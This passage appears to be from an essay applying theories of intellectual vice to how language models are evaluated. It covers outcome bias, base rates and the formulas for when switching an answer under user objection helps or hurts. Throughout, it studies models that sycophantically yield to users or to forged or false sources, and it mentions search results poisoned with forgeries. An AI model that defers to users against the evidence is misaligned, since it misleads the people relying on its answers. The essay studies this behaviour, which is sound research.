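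Dolin would add motives to the theory. Linda Zagzebski, Jason Baehr and others defend a motive-based theory, on which vices come from defects in what people want, such as caring too little about truth or too much about trivia. This theory gives the verdicts Dolin wants, because the lovers of trivia, the impatient and the indifferent all have faulty desires, while the overcorrectors sincerely want to think well. He concludes only that perhaps either bad effects or bad motives can make a trait a vice.

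Cassam denies that motives explain what makes vices bad. Closed-minded people can be passionate about knowledge but pursue it badly. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski links closed-mindedness to a desire for a firm answer rather than confusion, and Cassam sees nothing wrong with that desire unless it gets in the way of knowledge. A vice may also have no motive, since some writers are obscure for no reason. Madison compares two people who are equally open to counter-evidence, only one of whom is actively trying to believe what is true. It seems wrong to say that open-mindedness is a virtue in only one of them. Dolin points out that Cassam's arguments show at most that a vice doesn't need a bad motive. They leave open whether a bad motive is enough to make something a vice.

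The motive-based theory is hard to apply to language models and may not help a developer decide whether to change a model's habit. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested yielded about as much when the user wouldn't see the answer. On a motive-based theory, this partly defends the models, because it is evidence against a wish to please the user. But their answers would mislead users just as often whatever the motive. The developer should judge the habit by its effects, but may still want to know what causes it to predict where else it will appear.

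### Galileo and the demon

Madison defends an objection that James Montmarquet raised in 1987. It is aimed at virtue reliabilism, the theory that a trait is a virtue because it leads to true beliefs, but it applies to any theory that judges traits by results. Suppose that an evil demon has secretly arranged our world so that the traits we call vices are the best way to reach the truth. Galileo is open-minded, insightful and brave, but the demon makes sure he ends up with false beliefs, while his lazy, dogmatic and gullible brother Schmalileo always ends up with true ones. Madison thinks it would be absurd to conclude that Schmalileo is the one with the intellectual virtues.

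Zagzebski has replied that we count traits as virtues only because we think they lead to truth, and would stop if we found out they didn't. Madison answers that this is a claim about what we would think, and that we might be wrong, for instance because the evidence against open-mindedness was misleading.

Cassam's restriction to the actual world only partly answers the objection, because Montmarquet puts the demon in our world. An obstructivist can reply that we have no reason to believe in the demon, but the objection is about what would follow if he existed.

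Cassam's focus on knowledge gives the obstructivist a better reply. Schmalileo's beliefs are true, and in the demon's world his methods are reliable, but he has no rational basis for what he believes, so he knows nothing. Galileo has good reasons, but his beliefs are false, so he knows nothing either. Neither brother would gain any knowledge by adopting the other's habits, so an obstructivist doesn't have to prefer Schmalileo, as someone who counted true beliefs would. Still, most people will feel that Galileo is the better thinker, and obstructivism doesn't explain why, because it only makes the brothers equal.

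Madison also gives an example without a demon. Alys, an open-minded student of Welsh, asks whether any communities outside Wales speak the language natively. Her mischievous teacher says there are none, except perhaps a few on the English border. Alys reasonably believes this, but there is a Welsh-speaking settlement in Patagonia. If everything around her were a source of error, her open-mindedness would lead her to reasonable beliefs but no more truth than dogmatism would.

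A model that weighs its sources carefully is in Alys's position if someone has filled its search results with convincing forgeries. It might do better there by ignoring those results and keeping the answers it learned in training. If so, weighing sources would be a flaw in that setting under the obstruction criterion. This makes the criterion wrong for judging how well the model reasons, but useful for deciding whether to use the model in such a setting, provided that the verdict is always reported together with the setting.

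### Bad habits that serve a group

Levy and Alfano (2019) argue in *Knowledge From Vice* that people pass on much of what humanity knows through dispositions that look like vices. Cassava, a staple food in parts of South America, is highly toxic. The Tukanoans scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the fibre and starch, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. The poison acts slowly and affects only some people, so people could not easily learn by trial and error which steps matter. The crop reached West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the technique, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in some areas. A cook would keep her family safe by copying every step, but could poison them if she thought for herself and dropped the steps that seemed pointless.

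In an experiment by Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello, adults pulled sweets towards themselves with a rake held tines down, so that many sweets slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and lost fewer sweets, while children tended to copy the adults. By the usual standards the chimpanzees showed more intellectual virtue, but Levy and Alfano think humans depend on the children's habit of copying, because it preserves techniques that no one understands.

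They make a similar argument about myside bias, the tendency to scrutinize arguments for one's own side less than arguments for the other side. In a diverse enough group, this bias produces arguments for many positions and thorough criticism of each, so the group may arrive at the truth even if some members never accept it.

The cassava example raises a problem for Cassam's demand for a rational basis. If having one requires understanding why each step works, the cook doesn't know how to make cassava safe, and neither did the people who taught her. It seems better to say that trust in a source with a good record can be a rational basis. The same standard should apply to models, so a model that relies on a good medical reference has a basis for its answer even if it can't explain the chemistry.

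Levy and Alfano still don't call these dispositions virtues. People who copy blindly deserve little credit for what they learn, they aren't acting out of a love of knowledge, and nobody needs encouragement to do more of it. The habits are also undiscriminating. People buy a watch because a basketball star endorses it, and hearing one person repeat a claim persuades them as much as hearing it from several people independently. A model with that weakness would give in to any user who kept repeating a claim.

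Under the obstruction criterion, whether a shortcut counts as a flaw can depend on whether the model is a sole adviser or part of a group. A model that argues stubbornly for its first answer may be useful as one of several models in a debate but harmful as a patient's only source of advice. The benefit of bias also depends on the group's diversity. If everyone in the group consults the same model, they may all pick up the same slant, leaving nobody to criticise it.

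### Turning the criterion into a count

Cassam weighs gains against losses informally when he discusses forgetfulness. Forgetting destroys knowledge, but it also makes room for more, and much of what people forget is useless, so he doubts that forgetfulness is an obstacle to knowledge overall. An evaluator can do the same sum explicitly. For each case in a sample from the setting, work out whether the user would end up knowing the answer if the model followed the heuristic, and whether she would if it followed the chosen alternative. Knowledge is gained where she knows only with the heuristic, and lost where she knows only with the alternative. The net effect is

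net effect = sum over all cases of w × (K with the heuristic − K with the alternative)

where K is 1 if the user ends up knowing and 0 if she doesn't, and w is how much the question matters. If the result is negative, the heuristic costs more knowledge than it brings, compared with that alternative.

Suppose a library's chatbot gets 300 equally important questions about weekend opening times and answers 285 correctly. The heuristic is to add that it can't be sure and to suggest phoning the branch. A third of the users believe the answer anyway, a third phone and learn the right time, and a third give up. The 15 wrong answers are spread evenly across these groups. The alternative is to answer plainly, in which case every user believes the answer.

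| What the user ends up with | Plain answer | Answer with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the opening time | 285 | 195 |
| A false belief | 15 | 5 |
| No settled belief | 0 | 100 |

The hedge gains knowledge for the 5 users who would have believed a wrong answer but phoned instead, and loses it for the 95 who gave up on a right one, a net effect of 5 − 95 = −90. But the hedge does better on Driver's measure, because the ratio of true to false beliefs is 39 to 1 with the hedge and 19 to 1 with plain answers.

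The sum treats a false belief and no belief as equally bad, since neither is knowledge. This is a weakness wherever errors do harm. The evaluator can correct it by subtracting c points for each false belief, where one piece of knowledge is worth 1 point. Plain answers then score 285 − 15c and hedged answers 195 − 5c, so hedging is better if c is greater than 9. A wrong opening time is unlikely to be that harmful, but a wrong drug dose could be. Cassam's theory doesn't include a value for c, so the evaluator has to choose one and defend it.

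Knowledge is also harder to count than right answers. Evaluators can approximate it by counting an answer only if it is true, firm enough for the user to act on, and responsive to evidence. They can check the last condition by rerunning the conversation with the user claiming the opposite. If the chatbot agrees both times, its agreement gives the user no basis for her belief, even when she is right.

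The largest gap in the theory is that Cassam doesn't specify how much obstruction counts as "systematic". He once writes "normally or systematically", which suggests that a vice obstructs knowledge in most of its uses. The library's hedge obstructs knowledge in 95 of 300 uses, so on that reading it isn't a flaw. If "systematically" instead means doing more harm to knowledge than good, as Driver's formula suggests, the hedge is clearly a flaw, because it leads to 95 losses and only 5 gains. But a net loss of one in 300 would then also be enough, and chance could easily produce a loss that small.

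A sensible middle course is to require a net loss of knowledge that is too large to be chance, persists when the setting changes a little, and goes away when the model stops using the heuristic. This test doesn't settle how large a loss is tolerable. Losing one piece of knowledge in a thousand hardly matters when the questions are about library hours, but it may matter a great deal when they are about drug interactions. The evaluator has to set that limit before counting, based on what users stand to lose.

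## Judging by outcomes, and allowing for luck

An evaluator who uses the obstruction criterion has to choose a setting, an alternative and a limit on tolerable loss before judging a heuristic. Under the outcome criterion, she only has to check whether an answer was right, and she counts that use of the heuristic as good or bad accordingly.

### The case for results

This simplicity is very useful because two evaluators with the same answer key will give a model the same score, even if they disagree about what gullibility is or whether a model can have motives. They don't need a theory of character, or even a description of the rule the model followed.

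Developers also already record results. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, usually scores only the final answer. Developers often train models on mathematics and programming in the same way, rewarding an answer when an automatic check finds it correct. Chang and Geng (2026) point out in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* that this training method needs a way to verify the answer, which many medical and scientific questions don't offer at the time.

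Evaluators can also use results to correct their own judgment. An evaluator who trusts her own sense of good reasoning may favour answers that merely sound careful. If those answers keep turning out wrong, she will see the mistake when she counts the results.

Even critics of judging by results accept some of this. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, distinguish between what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If the judge can't tell what the decision maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision, which is why we hold inquiries into disasters and rarely into policies that went well. Results matter even more when the decision maker has a motive to misrepresent what she knew.

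An evaluator of language models can read everything in the prompt, but she can't see directly what the model learned in training. If the model confidently gives a wrong drug dose, the error is some evidence that it never had good grounds for the answer.

### Right answers from bad rules

Outcomes are an imperfect test of a rule, because luck sometimes makes a good rule give a wrong answer or a bad rule give a right one. Suppose a library's chatbot says that a branch closes at six, then changes its answer. It might be relying on a notice from the branch, which is a good rule if such notices are nearly always accurate. Or it might be following the bad rule of giving way to any user who objects twice.

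| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good heuristic | It adopts the time on the notice, and the notice is accurate. | It adopts the time on the notice, which has a misprint. |
| Bad heuristic | It gives way to a user who admits to guessing, and the guess is right. | It gives way to a user who admits to guessing, and the guess is wrong. |

The outcome criterion groups these cases by whether the answer was right, but a developer who wants to know which rule to keep needs them grouped by rule. A benchmark would give the model a point when it relied on a lucky guess and none when it relied on a misprinted notice. Training the model on those scores would reward it for listening to guessers and discourage it from reading notices.

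### How a known result distorts judgement

Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that an evaluator can't easily avoid this by using the answer key as a guide while still thinking about how well the model reasoned.

In the first one, 20 students rated the decisions in 15 short medical cases, from −3 for "incorrect and inexcusable" to 3 for clearly correct. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when told that the man died. Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

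The students learned nothing about the decision from the man's death that they didn't already know from the 8%. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no, even though they had taken it into account, and the eighth was unsure.

Readers of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew more than the text says. Baron and Hershey therefore tried gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing could know nothing beyond the stated odds. A man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on how a gamble he had turned down would have ended. When he took the $200, they rated that choice at 15.1 if he learned that the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 if he learned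 that it would have won.

In the last experiment, the bias favoured the worse decision maker. Students on a course about decision making imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that each red card won them both $20. The ordinary deck had 26 red cards and 26 black ones, and nobody knew the mix in the mystery deck. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, put the card back and drew next from the ordinary deck. Switching was a mistake if the first card was red, which suggested that the mystery deck had many red cards, but sensible if it was black. Yet when both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and only 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

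Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) later repeated the heart operation case in a larger study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They registered their plan in advance, recruited 707 people online and kept 692 after exclusions. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Both differences are large, at 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this replication as successful and records no others.

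The replication used a single scenario. Because no group read the case without a result, it can't show whether success raises people's ratings, failure lowers them, or both. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of its participants thought the result should count. Only 44 people said it shouldn't, and they still rated successes higher than failures, at 1.71 against 0.96. The evidence that people break their own rule comes from these 44 and from even smaller groups in the original study, so it is weaker than the evidence that results sway people's ratings.

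Someone who reads the Jupiter exchange knowing that Saturn is wrong is in much the same position as these raters. The model's apology looks feeble to her, but she might have called it open-minded if the user had been right. Baron and Hershey found that knowing about the bias doesn't remove it, and they recommend reviewing a bad decision from the decision maker's point of view. Raters can easily do this with a model by reading the conversation and judging whether the change of answer was reasonable before they see the answer key.

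Baron and Hershey think outcome bias arises partly because judging decisions by their results is a useful rule of thumb, which people carry over to cases where it doesn't fit. If they are right, outcome bias in an evaluator is the same kind of error as many of the faults she is looking for in the model.

### Judging by the evidence at the time

Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by whether the information the model had when it answered supported the change, not by whether the new answer is correct. Credible evidence can point to a wrong answer, and an unsupported claim can happen to be true. They argue that because the model doesn't have the answer key, judging the change by its result would "hold the model accountable for information it could not have used".

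Under a third option, the evidence criterion, using a heuristic is sound if the information available at the time supported the answer, whether or not the answer turned out to be correct.

Shapira and colleagues argue from fairness, but their argument also applies to a developer who isn't holding anyone to account and only wants a model that is right more often. Baron and Hershey observe that the result of a decision can't, by itself, improve that decision unless the person making it is clairvoyant. A developer can teach a model to trust branch notices more than guesses, but not to make an exception for notices that contain a misprint, because nothing in the prompt marks the misprint. If we count following the misprinted notice as a flaw, we are holding the model to a rule it couldn't follow.

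The criterion changes how one interprets the experiments. Shapira and colleagues found that models adopted a false claim far more often when it seemed to come from a credible source than when it was the user's own belief. An evaluator who counts wrong answers has to conclude that trusting experts, textbooks and lookup tools is a worse fault than deferring to the user. Under the evidence criterion, trusting those sources is more defensible, because an expert's word is usually better evidence than an unsupported opinion.

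The evidence criterion can also lead to a different judgment from both of the others at once. In each of these invented cases, the library's chatbot drops its first answer and adopts a claim that contradicts it.

| Case | Outcome criterion | Evidence criterion | Obstruction criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows a branch notice that has a rare misprint. | Fault | Sound | Sound |
| It follows a guesser who happens to be right, on a site where most guessers are wrong. | Sound | Fault | Fault |
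| It follows a user who gives no reason and is right. Only library staff can use this version, but nobody has told the chatbot. | Sound | Fault | Sound |
| It follows a convincing forged notice, on a site that someone has filled with forgeries. | Fault | Sound | Fault |

In the third case, deferring to users works well across the whole setting, but the chatbot has no reason to expect that. The developer can fix this by stating in the instructions that all users are staff. The chatbot would give the same answers, but it would then have a reason for them. In the fourth case, the problem is in the setting, so the developer should clean up the notices or stop the chatbot from using them. Retraining it to distrust notices in general would do harm on other sites.

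The evidence criterion is hard to apply because someone has to decide which evidence counts as available. What the model learned in training must count, or the model in the Jupiter exchange would have had nothing to set against the user's doubt. Evidence the model could have looked up but didn't is a harder case, but it seems fair to count it only when looking it up was easy and the question mattered, as with a drug interaction.

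The evaluator also has to decide how much support each piece of information gave. Shapira and colleagues say that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, would determine how much a model should change its confidence if its initial confidence and the source's reliability were known. In ordinary conversation they usually aren't, so the evaluator can reach a clear verdict with this criterion only in extreme cases.

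Finally, the evidence criterion still depends partly on results. A textbook is better evidence than a stranger's guess because textbooks have been right more often. If answers that raters call well supported turn out wrong half the time, the raters need to revise their idea of good support.

### Lucky results

Luck can make a bad rule look good in two ways. The first is a lucky result, as when the guesser is right about the closing time. Looking at more results helps correct for this kind of luck. Baron and Hershey compare it to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition. You can learn little about the mix from one card, but a long series of draws can reveal it.

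Suppose a model gives the right answer 9 times out of 10 when it uses some heuristic. We want to know its true success rate, meaning the share it would get right over very many cases of the same kind. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. It contains every true rate for which the observed share would lie within 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation expected at that rate. If p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

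(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Getting 9 right out of 10 and getting 900 right out of 1,000 both give an observed share of 90%. The interval runs from about 60 to 98% for the smaller sample and from about 88 to 92% for the larger one, so only the larger sample is enough to exclude a mediocre rule.

A simpler formula takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 9 out of 10, its upper end is about 109%, which is impossible. This is one reason to prefer Wilson's method for small samples.

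Mediocre rules do well in small tests more often than one might expect. A rule with a true success rate of 70% will get at least 9 out of 10 right about 15% of the time. A developer who tries ten such rules should expect one or two to score 9 or 10. If she keeps the best performer, its score will largely reflect luck, so she should test it again on new cases.

How large a sample needs to be also depends on how well the alternative does. If keeping the first answer is right 80% of the time, 9 out of 10 is little evidence that the heuristic does better, while 900 out of 1,000 is strong evidence. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. A thousand rewordings of one question about Jupiter will mostly succeed or fail together, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions.

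### Lucky settings

The second kind of luck comes from the setting, where a cue the model relies on happens to correlate with the truth. More results from the same setting can't reveal this luck, because the correlation holds there too.

Suppose a tutoring chatbot tells students whether their answers are right. One version agrees with every answer. A second version checks the working, accepting 90% of correct answers and rejecting 80% of wrong ones. The developer runs a pilot in which teachers write the messages. Teachers rarely get school questions wrong, so 950 of the 1,000 proposed answers are correct.

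| Test | Version that always agrees | Version that checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 950 correct answers, 50 wrong | 950 right | 895 right |
| Separated test: 500 correct answers, 500 wrong | 500 right | 850 right |

The version that never looks at the working did better in the pilot. Its Wilson interval, about 93 to 96%, accurately describes the success rate among teachers, but doesn't predict how the version will do when students arrive with more wrong answers. The developer might still feel sure of the result because the interval is narrow.

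In the second test, every message still contains the cue, a proposed answer, but the developer has chosen the messages so that this answer is as likely to be wrong as right. The version that always agrees is therefore right about half the time.

Chang and Geng prove a related result about learning from rewards. Suppose a hidden factor affects both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. X and Y will still rise and fall together, much as they would if X caused Y. A learner rewarded only on the basis of the X and Y it observes therefore gets no signal against the false belief that X causes Y, however long it trains. In a 500-round simulation, such a learner came to give the false belief a probability of 0.99. Another learner, which also recorded what happened to Y when it set X itself, lowered the probability to 0.01 within about 50 rounds.

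The second learner also used results, but they came from its own interventions. The theorem is therefore as much a reason to choose results better as to look beyond them. An evaluator does something similar when she sets the cue herself instead of relying on the cues users happen to supply.

A separated test has to include cases where the cue points to the truth as well as cases where it points away. If every claim in a test is false, a model that ignores all claims gets a perfect score. Shapira and colleagues avoided this by including correct claims in their comparison of models. CausalT5K, the main benchmark that Chang and Geng use, consists of causal questions designed so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. It can show whether a model takes the shortcut, but not how often the shortcut would mislead anyone in practice. Chang and Geng acknowledge that it favours their method.

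For the same reason, the score on a separated test doesn't predict how often a model will fail in use. The test helps to show which rule the tutoring chatbot follows. But the chatbot's students won't be wrong exactly half the time, so the developer still needs to know who will use it before she can say how often the rule will fail.

The connection between a cue and the truth is a matter of luck when it could easily break and neither the model nor the developer has any reason to think it will last. The connection in the pilot was lucky in this sense because the teachers were only standing in for students. If the tutoring service were only for teachers checking their own answer sheets, and the developer had built it for them, trusting their answers might be sensible.

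### What pooled results can show

Pooling results over many cases brings the outcome criterion much closer to the obstruction criterion. *The Anatomy of Vice* judges a trait by what it does systematically, which a single result can't show. A success rate can show it if the cases come from the right setting and the evaluator compares the rate with what the alternative would have achieved on the same cases.

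Pooling also gives up some of the simplicity that made judging by results attractive. To count 1,000 uses of a heuristic, the evaluator must say what makes them uses of the same heuristic, so the generality problem returns. She must also choose the setting. Two evaluators with the same answer key can disagree, since one may pool all cases where the model changed its answer and the other only those where the user gave no reason.

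Even when results are pooled, judging by outcomes differs from applying the obstruction criterion. The tutoring chatbot that always agrees could leave students with true beliefs, but they wouldn't have knowledge, because it would give them no reason to hold those beliefs. An ordinary accuracy score counts both refusals and false answers as failures, although they leave the user in different states. The obstruction criterion also covers similar settings that may not have produced any results yet.

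Pooled results from an ordinary setting, then, are good evidence of how often a heuristic succeeds there. If the evaluator adds cases where the cue and the truth differ, the results are also evidence of what the heuristic responds to. They are the main evidence for applying the obstruction criterion, though the evaluator still has to judge whether the right answers amount to knowledge. They don't replace the evidence criterion. In the staff-only library, a thousand successes would leave the chatbot's trust as unsupported as one success did, unless someone told the chatbot about them.

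### Criticising the reasoning instead

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an evaluator could judge that reasoning directly. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. A step may be false, or each step may be fine on its own but some are redundant or a necessary one is missing.

They also tested whether knowing the right answer helps models find errors in worked solutions. Four models looked for errors with or without the correct final answer. The difference was not significant in 11 of 12 comparisons and was negligible in the other. Ling and colleagues conclude that flawed reasoning doesn't come from uncertainty about the answer. That conclusion goes a little far, because finding errors in a given solution is a different task from reasoning well. But the result is relevant when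 one model checks another's reasoning, since giving the checker the correct answer may not help it find the faulty step.

Chang and Geng look at models that mistake correlation for causation. People who carry lighters get lung cancer more often, but banning lighters wouldn't prevent it, because smoking explains both. A model that reasons from correlation will get this wrong. The same reasoning will also produce the correct answer that giving up smoking lowers the risk of cancer, and training that looks only at the answer will reward it. Chang and Geng call the result "Reward Entrenchment", in which rewards for correct answers strengthen the bad reasoning that produced them.

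Their proposal, Epistemic Regret Minimization, adds a penalty for having the wrong causal picture. In outline, the quantity to minimise is

outcome error + λ × epistemic regret + μ × inconsistency

where λ and μ set how much the last two terms matter. Epistemic regret measures how far the model's predictions about the effects of an action differ from the effects observed. It can be greater than zero even when the answer was right, so a lucky success no longer looks perfect. Chang and Geng haven't trained a language model on this formula. Their experiments with language models test a simpler idea, which is to read the model's written reasoning, point out causal mistakes such as an overlooked common cause, and let the model try again.

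On the 170 questions GPT-4 Turbo had got wrong, asking "Are you sure?" led to a correct answer 31% of the time, and the causal critique 91%. On the 50 questions GPT-5.2 had got wrong, the figures were 24% and 78%. The critique's results are inflated because it drew on the benchmark's own explanation and included a hint that the answer was wrong, so the model received information about the outcome as well as criticism of its reasoning.

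A fairer test used critiques from a second model that saw only the question and the reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo then corrected 56% of its errors, compared with 34% when the critique contained no causal vocabulary. In about 300 tests on the two models, this kind of critique never made a model abandon a correct answer. Critiques that included a hint of error did so in 10 to 31% of cases. The difference suggests that the models gave up right answers out of deference to the hint, not because of the criticism itself.

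How much the causal critique helps is uncertain. Across experiments, plain re-asking corrected between 5% and 53% of GPT-4 Turbo's errors. In the comparison where it corrected 53%, the causal critique corrected 64%. With GPT-5.2, a structured critique of the same length without causal vocabulary worked about as well as the causal one, so for that model the benefit may come from being asked to go over the argument carefully.

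Another way to do without an answer key is to compare several attempts at the same problem. Ling and colleagues generate five attempts, keep the steps that recur and build a new solution from them. Compared with twelve alternatives, their method had the best accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. It relies on errors varying between attempts, and they warn that it can amplify a mistake that most attempts share. A shortcut that the model always takes is such a mistake. In one of Chang and Geng's comparisons, taking a majority vote over several attempts corrected only 31% of GPT-4 Turbo's errors, fewer than asking again did.

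As Chang and Geng acknowledge, criticism of reasoning is also limited because the reasoning a model writes down may not be the process that produced its answer. A chatbot might write that it has weighed a user's credentials, yet defer to users whether or not they have any. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would approve of it, and would have to vary the credentials to discover the problem.

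## Putting in the base rates

A rule can do well in one setting and badly in another, often because the base rates differ. A base rate is how common something is in a setting before anyone looks at the particular case. One example is the share of a model's first answers that are wrong.

### When switching pays

Suppose a model switches its answer whenever the user objects. The effect on its accuracy depends on four quantities:

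- p, the share of its first answers that are right
- f, the chance that a user objects to a right answer
- h, the chance that a user objects to a wrong answer
- q, the chance that the user's alternative is right when the model was wrong

If the first answer was right, switching spoils it, which happens on a share pf of all questions. If the first answer was wrong, users object on a share (1 − p)h of all questions, and switching repairs the answer in a fraction q of those cases. In the rest, one wrong answer replaces another and accuracy stays the same. So

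change in accuracy = (1 − p)hq − pf

and switching pays only if (1 − p)hq exceeds pf.

Let f be 0.1 and h be 0.6, so that users are six times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. The table shows what happens on 1,000 questions for a strong model and a weak one.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to right answers | 90 | 60 |
| Objections to wrong answers | 60 | 240 |
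| Share of objections in which the model was right | 60% | 20% |
| Net change in right answers if q = 1 | −30 | +180 |
| Net change in right answers if q = 0.5 | −60 | +60 |

The strong model is right in 60% of the disputes, even though its users are good at spotting errors, because it makes few errors. If it switches its answer in every dispute, it loses 90 right answers and corrects at most 60 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls even if every user who catches an error knows the right answer (q = 1). The weak model loses 60 right answers and corrects 240q wrong ones, so its accuracy rises if q is above 0.25.

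On a yes-or-no question, q is always 1. In the Jupiter exchange, the user named no other planet, so q would be the chance that the model's second choice was right, given that its first was wrong.

The gains from switching equal the losses when p, the share of first answers that are right, is hq ÷ (hq + f). Below this break-even point, the gains are larger than the losses.

Real users may be much worse at spotting errors than simulated ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis in which a language model judged who was right after an assistant had disagreed with a user. Real users pushed back 19.3% of the time when the assistant was right and 23.8% when it was wrong, so their objections were only weak evidence of an error. Users simulated by a language model pushed back 21.1% and 48.8% of the time, respectively. Experts can do better. In *EduPanel*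 (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings.

| Who objects | f | h | Break-even p if q = 1 | Break-even p if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the invented example | 0.10 | 0.60 | 86% | 75% |
| Experts checking video ratings | 0.10 | 0.44 | 81% | 69% |
| A language model playing the user | 0.21 | 0.49 | 70% | 54% |
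| Real users | 0.19 | 0.24 | 55% | 38% |

A developer who tested the habit only on simulated users would overrate it. The figures for real users are uncertain, though. When a different model judged 150 conversations, real users pushed back on 14% of right answers and 27% of wrong ones, which raises the break-even point to 66% if q is 1.

### When the model improves

The same habit can be sound in a weak model and become a flaw as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong first answers to correct and more right ones to lose. With f at 0.1, h at 0.6 and q at 0.5, switching raises the weak model's accuracy from 60% to 66% and lowers the strong model's from 90% to 84%. If these are two versions of one product, the developer has raised the accuracy of first answers by 30 points, but the accuracy of the final answers by only 18.

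Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a similar result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* for models that reconsider their answers over several rounds. If the chance of keeping a right answer and the chance of repairing a wrong one stay constant, accuracy moves towards the same final value, rising if it starts below that value and falling if it starts above. When they varied the starting accuracy in experiments, the final accuracy did converge on one value. Repeated switching in the invented example would likewise bring both models to 75%, the break-even point.

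The other quantities may also worsen. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest. If a better model's remaining errors are subtler, users will miss more of them, which will lower both h and the break-even point.

Sometimes a shortcut is useful only because it offsets another fault. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule. Deferring to the user nearly always brought models closer to the correct figure when they had updated too little on the evidence, but it made the error worse when they had updated too much. A developer who corrected the under-updating would therefore need to test the deference again.

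### Models that switch only sometimes

Few models give way to every objection. Let k be the chance that a model drops a right answer when someone challenges it, and c the chance that it repairs a wrong one. The rule becomes

change in accuracy = (1 − p)hc − pfk

and switching every time is the special case where k is 1 and c equals q.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured k and c in four small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", wrote a reply and answered again. OLMo-2 7B started at 59.0% correct on a set of general exam questions, below its break-even point of 63%, and gained 2.2 points after the challenge. On a set of school science questions, it started at 76.6%, above its break-even point of 74%, and lost 1.2 points. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but they show how one model can pass on one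 set and fail on another.

Lee challenged every answer, so f and h were both 1 and an objection carried no information about whether the model was wrong. If users instead objected to 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and k and c stayed the same, OLMo-2 7B would gain about 4 points on the science questions.

Whether the habit helps can also depend on how long the reply is allowed to be. Qwen3-4B lost 1.3 points on the exam questions when its reply to the challenge was limited to 96 tokens, or word pieces. With 1,024 tokens it gained 5.7 points, mainly because it corrected 43% of its wrong answers instead of 12%. A developer who caps replies to save money could therefore turn a useful habit into a harmless or slightly harmful one.

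### The base rate inside a test set

Every test set has its own values of p, f, h and q, whether or not its designers had a real setting in mind. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tests models on 1,000 questions that every model initially answered correctly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) is stricter and keeps only questions that the model still answers correctly when the answer options swap places.

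In both tests p is 1, so there are no errors to repair and every switch is a loss. Such tests measure k well, but they can't show whether giving way is a flaw in practice, because they leave out every case in which it could help.

Shapira and colleagues compared models on a set in which half of the first answers were wrong, so p was 0.5. Suppose the user objects to every answer and names the right one whenever the model has missed it. On that set, the accuracy of a model that always switched would stay the same. If 90% of the first answers were right, the same model's accuracy would fall by 80 points under the same objections.

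*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) fixes q as well. A language model objects to each answer, arguing for the true answer if the first one was wrong and for an invented wrong answer if it was right. So q is 1, although a real user who notices an error may not have a better answer.

Some scores hide the base rate by adding good and bad changes together. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval, a benchmark of mathematical and medical questions, counts any change in correctness as sycophancy, even from wrong to right. *PARROT* (2025) reports that SycEval's overall rate is near 58% and that most of the changes are corrections. SycEval also reports the two kinds of change separately. Those are the figures to use, because a model could lower its overall rate by refusing good corrections.

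The count of wrong first answers may be too high. If a scoring program can't find the answer in a model's reply, it marks the reply as an error, even if the answer is correct. When the model later repeats that answer more legibly, the program counts a repair. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) studied models that reviewed their own answers. In the 12 tests where many replies were unreadable, changes in readability affected the score more than changes in the answers did.

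### Reweighting results to the setting of use

An evaluator can correct for a test's base rate if the test reports k and c separately. She takes p, f and h from the setting where people will use the model and puts all five numbers into the formula. Suppose that, when challenged, a model abandons 20% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. If half its first answers are right and every answer is challenged, its accuracy rises by 10 points. In a product where 90% of first answers are right and users challenge them at the rates measured for real users, its accuracy falls by about 2.5 points.

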